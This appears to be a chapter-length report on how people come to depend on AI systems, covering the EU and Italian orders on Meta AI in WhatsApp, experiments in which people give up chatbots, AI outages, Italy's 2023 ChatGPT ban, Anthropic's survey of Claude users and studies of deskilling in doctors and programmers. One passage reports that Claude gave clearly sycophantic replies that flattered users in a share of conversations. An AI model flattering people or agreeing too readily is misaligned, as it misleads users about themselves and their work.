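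WhatsApp's assistant came at no extra charge, but users had no equivalent of the Classic plan. The BBC reported in April 2025 that WhatsApp called the assistant "optional" although people couldn't turn it off. They could ignore it or leave WhatsApp, but leaving is hard for anyone whose family, football team or child's class makes plans there.

In July, the Italian Competition Authority raised the concern that Meta might be using WhatsApp's popularity, rather than merit, to gain customers for its assistant. It was also concerned that users might become "locked in" or functionally dependent on Meta AI, partly because its answers seemed to become more useful as it drew on what people had told it over time. Competition regulators rarely speak so directly about dependence on AI, but this was a prediction, and the authority did not publish evidence that WhatsApp users had already become dependent.

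In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp, excluding other companies' AI assistants, which people had been able to message through the app as they would a friend. The Italian Competition Authority widened its investigation in November and warned that the damage to competition might be irreparable, because consumers have a "limited propensity to change their habits". On 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority, *Meta AI*, 2025).

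The European Commission, which had opened its own investigation in December 2025, then took over the case. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, a news agency report of 8 June 2026, the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in April 2026, so the Italian authority no longer had the power to continue and closed its proceedings without clearing Meta.

Meta had meanwhile let rival assistants back in from March 2026, but charged them a fee. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier access until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use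 for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that, in the decision, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The order is provisional, and the Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

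The Italian and European orders both concerned rivals' access to WhatsApp. Neither required Meta to remove its own assistant from the search bar, so the orders help people who want a different assistant but not those who want none.

The regulators had a good reason to act before they could prove harm. If they had waited until most people were attached to Meta AI, rival companies might have given up, leaving little to switch to. But smart speakers cast doubt on how much a prominent position achieves by itself. Amazon and Google put their assistants in kitchens and living rooms, and people still used them mainly for music and timers. WhatsApp's search bar may prove more effective, since people already open the app many times a day and a chatbot can help with far more than a speaker could. Testing this would mean separating people who sought out Meta AI from people who tapped it by accident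 while looking for a message, and comparing how many in each group came back.

### When everyone else is using it

People can also adopt a technology that they would rather nobody had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with more than 1,000 college students. They first asked how much money students would want to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the app. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually infer that the apps were worth at least that much to them.

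The economists then asked about a deactivation that would include other students. Instead of requiring payment, users were now willing to pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Students without an account would have paid more for the others to leave: $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

The first set of figures therefore reflected both the pleasure of using the app and the disadvantage of being the only one without it. Once that disadvantage was removed, many students preferred to have no app. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap: each user is right to keep using the product as long as the others do, but is worse off because it exists. They estimated that this was true of 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users.

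The friend without a mobile phone was in a similar position, though most people who own one are presumably glad that mobile phones exist. When people expect each other to use a technology, they are trapped only if they would prefer everyone to stop.

AI could create such a trap in a different way, through comparison with other users. A student who gives up chatbots can still talk to everyone in the class, unlike someone who leaves Instagram and misses the conversation, but may get lower grades. Suppose thirty students write essays and the teacher gives the top grade to the best five. A student who starts using a chatbot to improve the prose may move up. If all thirty do, the ranking may end up roughly where it began, but anyone who stops will probably fall. Each student then has a reason to continue, even those who think they are learning less.

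This reasoning applies to only some of what students do with AI. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a step in a chemistry problem benefits even if the whole class does the same, because understanding chemistry is useful whatever the others know. A trap is most likely where people use AI mainly to look at least as good as other people, as with application letters and graded coursework.

To identify a trap, a researcher needs to know whether a student uses AI, whether they would stop alone, and whether they would stop if their classmates did. Support for a ban is not enough evidence, because students may support one for different reasons. Some may feel pressured to use AI, but a student who never uses it and thinks it is cheating might also vote for a ban, as might one who worries about the environment. It would also help to attach real consequences to the answers, as Bursztyn and colleagues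 did by paying students to deactivate their accounts, because people can support a ban in a questionnaire without giving anything up.

A school has more power to undo a trap than a group of friends. It can move an essay into a supervised room, so that nobody is at a disadvantage for writing without AI. A rule against using AI for homework is harder to maintain, because students can't see whether their classmates have used a chatbot, and those who obey may suspect they are the only ones.

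### Agents with accounts, memories and permissions

Several companies now sell personal agents, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI released an early one, Operator, to Pro subscribers in January 2025. It carried out tasks in a web browser.

People choose to sign up for these agents, but they may come to rely on them without ever deciding to, because the agents can take over a household's tasks one at a time. Three features make leaving an agent harder than closing a chatbot.

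Access to accounts is the simplest source of dependence. Suppose a mother connects an agent to her email, her calendar, a supermarket and the payment system at her children's school. Typically she signs in to each service once and authorises the agent to act for her, so it doesn't need to ask for a password again. To change to another company's agent, she must authorise the new one with every service and cancel the old one's access. This might take a tedious evening, but it isn't a serious obstacle. She may have more trouble if she wants to do the tasks herself again and has forgotten how to find the school's payment page.

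Stored memory takes longer to replace. Over a year, the agent might record that one child is allergic to nuts, that the other has outgrown size 3 shoes and that their grandmother prefers a telephone call. The mother told it some of this, and it inferred the rest from her emails and orders. She could write down the allergy for a new agent, but not the details she has forgotten telling the old one. The Italian authority raised this concern when it predicted that people would find Meta AI more useful the longer they used it.

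Companies trying to win customers have a reason to make switching easier. Anthropic, for example, lets people import into Claude what another chatbot has remembered about them. European data protection law also gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. Under official guidance, that right does not cover what the company has inferred from the data. So the mother could probably recover the messages in which she mentioned shoes, but might not be entitled to the agent's conclusion about the next size.

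Standing permissions are instructions that stay in force until someone withdraws them. The mother might tell the agent to reorder washing powder whenever it costs less than £10, accept any dentist's appointment after four o'clock and renew the car insurance if the price rises by less than 5%. Each rule saves her a small decision. After a year or two, the household's timetable may depend on dozens of these rules, some of which she has forgotten.

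If she cancels the agent, the rules stop working without any immediate sign. She may not find out that her insurance has lapsed until she needs it. Without a complete list of what the agent does for her, she can't leave safely or judge how dependent she is.

Portable memories and open access make it easier to switch to a competing agent, and they are the measures competition regulators can most easily demand. They may also make it easier to rely on agents in general, since people need not fear being stuck with a bad one. But someone who wants to give up agents and do the tasks themselves needs different things, such as a supermarket site designed for people as well as agents, a dentist who still answers the telephone, and some recent practice at comparing insurance.

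There is very little evidence about whether any of this happens. A company's count of people who have set up an agent doesn't show how many of them connected an email account, gave a standing permission or came back after the first week. Amazon's experience with its speakers suggests that the number who came back could be much lower. Personal agents are also too new for anyone to know how hard people will find it to stop using one after relying on it for many years. It is reasonable to infer from how agents work that they become harder to leave over time, but researchers have not yet measured this in people's homes.

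## What happens when people go without AI

The New York deprivation study was possible only because of a fire in 1975. Researchers studying AI can instead pay people to stop using chatbots for a few days or weeks and see how they manage.

People can find it hard to go without AI for different reasons. Suppose an office worker normally uses a chatbot to correct her emails in a foreign language. Without it, she may take longer over each one or send it with mistakes, which is an inconvenience. She may get the same help from a colleague or another program, which is substitution. Or she may know too little of the language to write the email at all, which is inability. Inability is the clearest evidence of dependence. Substitution shows that an alternative still exists, though it may not last if the colleague tires of helping.

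### Four working days

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea to do without chatbots for four working days. The researchers screened them with a questionnaire about dependence. Six were students, and the others included a DJ and a private English teacher. Whenever participants wanted to use a chatbot, they wrote in an online diary what they would have asked and what they did instead. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each of them for about an hour.

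They mostly described inconvenience. They found it hard work to think up search terms for Google, although they had once done it without thinking. One graduate student stopped polishing her English messages to her professor and decided they didn't have to be perfect.

Participants had trouble replacing AI with help from other people because they disliked asking for it. One feared seeming like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But two of those who did ask found people more helpful than a chatbot.

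The clearest case of inability was an undergraduate who said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. She didn't have to try during the four days because no coding assignment was due that week. If one had been, she would not have joined the study.

Some participants also put tasks off until they could use a chatbot again. In a study this short, this looks like an inconvenience, but if the chatbot never came back, they would have to find another way to do those tasks or leave them undone.

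One student's professor had told him to use a chatbot to get his paperwork over with, so he was resisting his professor's advice as well as his own habits. The advice is a clearer example of reciprocal expectation than any in the Jigsaw interviews.

The diaries can't show how often people felt they needed AI. Each participant had to write at least five entries a day, and the total of 200 entries is exactly the minimum this rule required. Some participants may have searched their day for a fifth occasion to report.

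### Two weeks with the assistants blocked

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger experiment, run between May and July 2026 with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device.

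The people who stopped for one day were the comparison group. They had also agreed to give up AI, so their expectations should have been closer to the two-week group's than those of people who carried on as usual.

Unlike the women who used Replika for company, about 84% of these participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

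The table shows how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations | Probability if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 2.8% |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 1.9% |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | 1.5% |
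| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.7% |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | 7.7% |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 58% |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | 1.6% |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If 100 typical participants stood in a line from least to most lonely, a change of −0.10 standard deviations would move the person in the middle about four places towards the less lonely end. In a similar line for in-person contact, the increase would move the middle person about seven places towards the end with more contact. Most people would probably not notice changes this small in a friend.

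The loneliness figure is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a study detects an effect much smaller than it was designed for, the estimate is often too high. They found no significant change in mood or general well-being.

The evidence on socialising is a little stronger because the gap between the groups in daily interactions and time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, people described an improvement in 41.5% of answers and little or no change in 42.3%. Some had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues, but people explicitly mentioned turning to others instead of AI in only 7.7% of answers. Others said they had spent less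 time on their devices or paid more attention to conversations.

Zhao and colleagues argue that AI may displace everyday contact even when people use it for practical tasks. This is plausible, and because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for either a day or a fortnight, the evidence is much more convincing than a survey comparing users with non-users. However, participants knew how long they had given up AI for, and those who did so for a fortnight may have made a deliberate effort to see friends. The repeated questions about socialising could also have encouraged them to do this.

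More of the one-day group also dropped out. In that group, 74% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the two-week group. This may be because the bonus for abstaining was $5.71 for one day and $80 for two weeks. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts. OpenAI's research funding helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis.

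### Older accounts and heavier use

When people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Daily time spent on AI made practically no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more changes for long-time users when they stop because they have built AI more deeply into their routines over the years, which would be a case of incorporation.

But people who signed up in 2022 or 2023 may differ from later users in their jobs or their interest in technology, and these differences could explain the result. Participants also estimated their own daily time on ChatGPT, and all of them used it for at least 15 minutes a day. Both facts would make it harder to detect a relationship with heavy use.

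Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered a further survey. The two-week group were still less lonely than the others and now also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. They said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. It is therefore unclear whether the difference in loneliness persisted because of a lasting cut in ChatGPT use.

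### What unchanged working hours leave out

The two groups spent similar amounts of time working, which Zhao and colleagues take to suggest that people did not socialise at the expense of their work. But someone employed from nine to five will usually work those hours with or without ChatGPT, and may finish four reports a week without it instead of six. The researchers did not measure how much people produced, how good it was or what they put off until the fortnight was over. In the Korean study, by contrast, the English teacher took so much longer to prepare materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

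The loneliness result doesn't settle the question of dependence either, because it is evidence about a possible harm from using AI, whereas dependence concerns the harm from going without it. A person could easily give up a chatbot that makes them lonelier, while someone whose social life would improve without AI could be unable to do their job without it.

Compliance is somewhat more informative. Of the 306 people assigned to stop for two weeks, 214, or 70%, completed the final survey of that period with no known lapse. Another 49 completed it but had used AI, and the rest dropped out. The reasons for these lapses would matter, since one person may have opened ChatGPT out of habit and another to meet a deadline they would otherwise have missed. The true number of lapses could be higher, because the extension blocked websites only in Chrome and the researchers relied on people's own reports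 about other assistants on their phones.

### Who will stop for $40 a week?

To join, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A freelance programmer who would lose $500 of work had a good reason to refuse, as did anyone whose employer required them to use AI. The experiment therefore left out many of the people who would have found it hardest to stop. The effect on their work would probably have been worse, but the effect on their loneliness is hard to guess.

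The refusals are a possible measure of reliance. Economists use the term "willingness to accept" for the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. The experiment shows only that this amount was $40 a week or less for its participants. The researchers screened 7,900 people and report that 2,895 would accept the payment, but the recruitment figures don't separate people who refused the money from those who failed to qualify for other reasons.

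METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had trouble with refusals of this kind (METR, 2026). In early 2025 it had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, with the tasks done without AI as the comparison group.

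By February 2026, METR no longer trusted its comparison of programming with and without AI. More programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

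When programmers withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, the study underestimates how much time AI saves. If AI would save a programmer a great deal of time on only one of ten tasks, keeping that one out of the study leaves nine on which AI makes little difference. METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. It thinks the real gain was probably larger.

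These programmers had a median of ten years' experience in open-source work, so most must have learned to program without AI agents. Their reluctance to work without AI is therefore better evidence of inconvenience than of inability. But it was strong enough to outweigh the extra pay. METR paid them by the hour, so a task that took twenty hours without AI would have earned them ten times as much as the same task done in two hours with it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

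This reluctance is hard to put a price on because METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the experiments. METR believes that programmers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, but that the lower rate also contributed. To find out whether people are becoming less willing to stop using AI, researchers would have to offer comparable groups the same payments each year, adjusted for inflation, and publish how many refused.

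Even then, the price people ask depends on more than how much they rely on AI. A student may accept $40 that a better-paid surgeon would refuse, even if the student relies on AI more. People may also ask for a lot of money to give up a product they enjoy but could easily live without. And as with TikTok, a worker who asks for $300 to give up AI for a week may fear falling behind colleagues who keep using it. Asking which tasks the worker couldn't finish without AI would help show whether the price reflects that fear or an inability to do the work.

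### When the services fail

An AI outage, like the telephone fire, affects people who would never volunteer for an experiment. On 3 September 2026, three of the main American AI services failed at overlapping times. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Claude began returning more errors at about 13:23 UTC, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, followed seven minutes later. ChatGPT's problems started more than an hour after that. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the first fault in about half an hour, while some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

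Some of the Korean participants normally switched to another chatbot when they wanted a second opinion. Switching is quick and works well when only one company has a fault, but for part of that morning many people would have found their second choice failing too. The programming tool Cursor also lost some functions because it relied on other companies' models, according to 凤凰网's *海外三大AI模型集体宕机近4小时！智谱X平台发文：我们还在线* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its users may not have known which companies they were relying on, just as New Yorkers in 1975 could not see how many exchanges shared a building. The companies have not identified a common cause. The Chinese AI company Zhipu, whose service was still running, posted "We are still up" and offered free use at night.

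The number of outage reports users file is a poor measure of dependence. The Chinese account gives a peak of more than 37,000 reports about OpenAI's services, but someone annoyed for ten minutes can file one as easily as someone who misses a deadline. Jokes are an even poorer measure. During a Claude outage on 24 February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity across Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%. Nobody had measured this, but NDTV used the figure in its headline, *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

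Financial markets provide better data, because exchanges record every trade. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes research on eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume was roughly 10% below its usual level. The drop began about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger for companies that had published news that day, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret news before deciding whether to trade. A separate analysis, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He), found that trading by individual investors fell 5.6% during outages.

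A 10% fall is surprisingly large for a chatbot that had been public for less than a year, especially in markets where computers do much of the trading. The researchers checked whether other services failed at the same times, but there were only eight outages, so a few unusual afternoons could strongly affect the result. Investors may also have been able to trade without ChatGPT. Some may have read the news themselves and decided not to trade, and others may have waited until ChatGPT came back.

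### Italy's ban in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and people there could not use it normally for about four weeks. ChatGPT was then four months old and much less capable than the assistants of 2026, so the ban is useful mainly as a historical case of a whole country losing a chatbot at once.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023 also shows why a first result should be treated with caution. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using public records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It reported that Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days of the ban, but then returned to normal.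 Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs) and more of them used the Tor network, both of which can get around blocks.

The same economists replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used records from more than 36,000 people and several measures of output. This time they found no general fall in output among experienced programmers, though they did slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more during the ban, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

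Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion by following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4%, and that beginners gained most from having it. They argue that the earlier research, which covered only four working days on each side of the ban, was too short to capture cycles of design, testing and feedback. A longer period captures these cycles better but leaves more time for something else to change in Italy. The two teams also counted different kinds of activity. It remains uncertain whether ChatGPT helped or hindered beginners.

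On any of these estimates, most programming in Italy continued. People could still use VPNs and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, so the ban tested how well they could find a substitute for ChatGPT rather than whether they could manage without AI.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during Italy's ban on ChatGPT, financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The Italian analysts could presumably still write forecasts without ChatGPT, but they were competing with analysts abroad who could use it.

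## Choice, habit and skill over six months of use

People form routines over months, so a fortnight without AI can't show how their use of it changes. To find out, researchers have to question the same users twice. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 of its paying customers who used Claude regularly, and in September it surveyed 624 of them again. It published the results in December as *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026).

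Participants answered questions about four aspects of their wellbeing: life satisfaction, capability (how skilled and able they felt), self-knowledge and relationships. Anthropic compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. An AI also interviewed many of them about how AI had affected their skills and relationships. In March, 70% said their lives were going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

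### Using AI on purpose

Anthropic also measured intentionality, its term for how far people use AI on purpose and control how much they use it. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with several statements, and their answers gave a score out of five. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) gives the share who agreed with each statement in March.

Most people (86%) said that using AI was a considered choice. Linda Bell, who washed her clothes by hand, had also considered her options. People can think carefully about AI and still become dependent on it, for example if they conclude that their job leaves them no alternative.

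A smaller majority, 76%, felt in control of how often and how much they used AI, and 69% said they could easily go a whole day without it. The second statement comes closest to measuring dependence, but a day is short, and how easy it is to go without AI depends on the day. For example, the Korean undergraduate who relied on ChatGPT for coding had no assignment due during her four days without it. Anthropic did not ask anyone to try going without AI, whereas Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment.

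Finally, 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. Agreeing presumably lowers a person's score. Habit alone is a weak sign of dependence, as it is with watching television every night.

The statements cover choice, control, dependence and habit, which don't always go together. A programmer might use AI very deliberately and still be unable to finish a working day without it. People who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored slightly lower than others on intentionality but higher on capability. A single score would not show these combinations, so the separate answers are more useful for studying dependence.

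According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the findings, people agreed significantly less in September than in March that their use was a considered choice and that they controlled how much they used AI. Overall intentionality did not change significantly, possibly because the two falls were small or because answers to the other statements moved the other way.

Domestication researchers would expect something like this, because once people have built a technology into their routines, they stop deciding each time whether to use it. Another possible explanation is that some participants' employers or search engines added an AI assistant over the summer. Those participants could truthfully say in September that they had less choice about using AI, even if they used Claude exactly as before.

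Older people scored higher for intentionality, averaging 4.50 among those aged 65 and over compared with 3.54 among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic suggests that older people have settled ways of working and fit AI into them more consciously. The difference may also reflect who subscribes. A 70-year-old who pays for Claude probably made a deliberate choice to do so, whereas a student may have signed up because their classmates had.

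### Hours of use and wellbeing

How long and on how many days people used Claude's chat app had almost no relationship with any of the four wellbeing measures. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, though there were few of them. Intentionality was more clearly related to wellbeing, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in intentionality account statistically for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge and 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

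Some people give high ratings whatever the question. When Anthropic allowed for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. The link with self-knowledge may come partly from how the questions overlap, because someone who says they know their own mind will probably also say they use AI by choice. Anthropic acknowledges it can't tell whether the way people use AI affects their wellbeing, the reverse is true, or something else affects both.

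Of the 578 people interviewed about their relationships, 48% said AI had not changed those relationships, and 7% said they now turned to AI instead of asking other people for help. Participants' ratings of their relationships did not change significantly over the six months, but people may not notice a small effect, particularly if they have nothing to compare their social lives with.

### A small fall at the wrong time of year

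Capability was the only one of the four measures to fall significantly, from an average of 4.21 to 4.12 out of five. That is the same as nine people in a group of 100 dropping by one point while the rest stay the same. Among people aged 18 to 24, the average fell by 0.27, three times as much.

Answers fell most on whether people were continually building new knowledge and skills, which 92% had agreed they were doing in March. Anthropic interprets this as people feeling that they were improving more slowly than before, which is different from feeling less able. Someone who learned a lot in their first months with Claude could be learning less by September and still be better at their job than in March.

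Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a more sensational Chinese report, adds that people who increased their use felt slightly more capable. This makes it harder to blame heavier use for the fall, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Participants may also have used other companies' assistants, and two people who each spend an hour a day with Claude may use it very differently, with one asking it to explain a proof and the other pasting in homework questions.

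Timing may also explain some of the fall in confidence. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and a new employee surrounded by experienced colleagues may well feel less capable than they did as a student in March. Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it can't say whether their confidence also fell.

Claude had changed in the meantime. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies, in which Claude flattered people or agreed with them too readily. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%. A less flattering chatbot might leave people with a lower opinion of their own abilities. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since people who felt more capable tended to receive fewer sycophantic replies, but a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret when the product keeps changing.

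Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports comments from two outside experts. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, questioned whether the results apply to other people and told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". Anthropic wrote its own questions, and answers to statements meant to measure the same thing were only moderately consistent (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.60 and 0.69, and researchers often look for at least 0.70). Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted that the company had a conflict of interest but said that the findings matched his own observations.

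Dropout is a more serious problem for studying dependence. Only 28% of the March participants answered again in September. People who had cancelled their subscription were probably less likely to reply, and they are the ones who could have said how hard it was to stop.

### Resignation

Some participants felt that AI had extended what they could do, which Anthropic calls augmentation. Others accepted AI reluctantly because they saw no way to avoid it, an attitude Anthropic calls resignation. One programmer missed writing code by hand but thought there was no going back.

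People who felt augmented reported somewhat higher wellbeing, and those who felt resigned reported lower. According to 凤凰网, going from no resignation to the maximum was associated with a drop of almost one point out of five in life satisfaction and 1.05 points in relationships. The difference between two typical users would be much smaller. Unhappy people may also take a gloomier view of AI.

A resigned user may not be dependent. The programmer could presumably still write code by hand, slowly, and was responding to what had become normal in the profession. Ling would recognise this as a case in which a person's own desire does not decide what they do. Asking whether AI use is "a considered choice" may not detect resignation, because the programmer had evidently considered the matter. A resigned user might also prefer that nobody used AI, as many students did with TikTok, but Anthropic would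 have had to ask about that separately.

### Skills that only work with AI

An AI interviewed 535 participants about their abilities, and Anthropic sorted 1,221 descriptions of particular skills by what had happened to each skill. Four in five people said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, 29% said they had handed one over to AI, and 15% said one had got worse. These groups overlap because people described more than one skill.

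The same skill changed in different ways for different people. Of 125 descriptions of writing code line by line, 31% were of a new skill, 32% were of a skill the person had handed over to AI, and 17% were of a skill that was deteriorating. Anthropic suggests that people who could not program before had started to with AI's help, while experienced programmers practised less because they had moved on to other work.

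People might lose many of the new skills without AI. Anthropic classified 69% of the descriptions of new skills as involving reliance on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of improved existing skills. Half of the new skills were in programming, and 35% involved building complete applications or automated workflows.

Suppose a father with no programming experience uses Claude to build an app that schedules lifts to football practice. If he loses access to Claude the next day, he is no worse off than before he built it. A year later, the other parents may have stopped sharing phone numbers and keeping their own lists. If the app breaks then, he can't repair it without Claude, and the families no longer have their old arrangement to fall back on. His skill relied on AI just as much on the first day, but the families came to depend on it only after they had reorganised around the app.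 The 69% therefore measures how fragile the new skills are, and finding out who would suffer if they failed would require a further question.

People probably also underreport the skills they have lost. Someone who has Claude write all her first drafts has no occasion to notice that she has become worse at writing them. Among people aged 18 to 24, 25% mentioned at least one skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. The younger group may have been losing more skills, or they may have noticed the loss because they had recently sat an exam without AI.

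It also matters which skill is lost. Forgetting how to write a loop by hand is much like forgetting celestial navigation, but losing the ability to think a question through would probably count as disempowering under Sharma and colleagues' definition. 凤凰网 reports that nearly four in ten of the people who mentioned independent thinking said theirs had weakened, though probably only a few dozen people mentioned it.

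Surprisingly, people who said a skill had deteriorated did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may have begun to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. A programmer who has become worse at writing code by hand can still deliver the same work with Claude, so "I can do this" remains true on an ordinary day. If so, their ratings are a poor guide to how they would manage during an outage, and finding that out would require testing them on a task without AI.

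### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a small camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can now analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors who got used to this help became worse at finding adenomas without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study used records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those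 648 patients.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since one at least this large would occur about 0.9% of the time if nothing had really changed. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two sets of colonoscopies.

But this was not a randomised trial, so the patients, the season or something else at the centres might explain the fall. When the study came out, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that one possible cause was the rise in colonoscopies between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would miss more adenomas whether or not they had ever used AI.

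Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept the skill of recognising an adenoma but looked less carefully because they had got used to the system alerting them. The commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* describes the result as a possible effect on doctors' behaviour and urges caution. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed, but a doctor might regain the habit of searching carefully within days, while a lost skill would need retraining.

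Training with AI may have the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained conventionally. This is plausible, because beginners can learn what an adenoma looks like by seeing the system mark one. But the study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

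Both teams worked from existing records. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) chose a prospective trial, a stronger design in which researchers plan the comparison before they collect the results. They included doctors with different levels of experience, which lets them look for learning and deskilling in the same trial.

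### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a randomised experiment for Anthropic on people who were still learning a skill. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that helps a program handle several jobs at once. None of the programmers knew Trio. Half could use an AI assistant in a side panel, and the rest worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

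The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, so they had more practice at this. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was small partly because some of them spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

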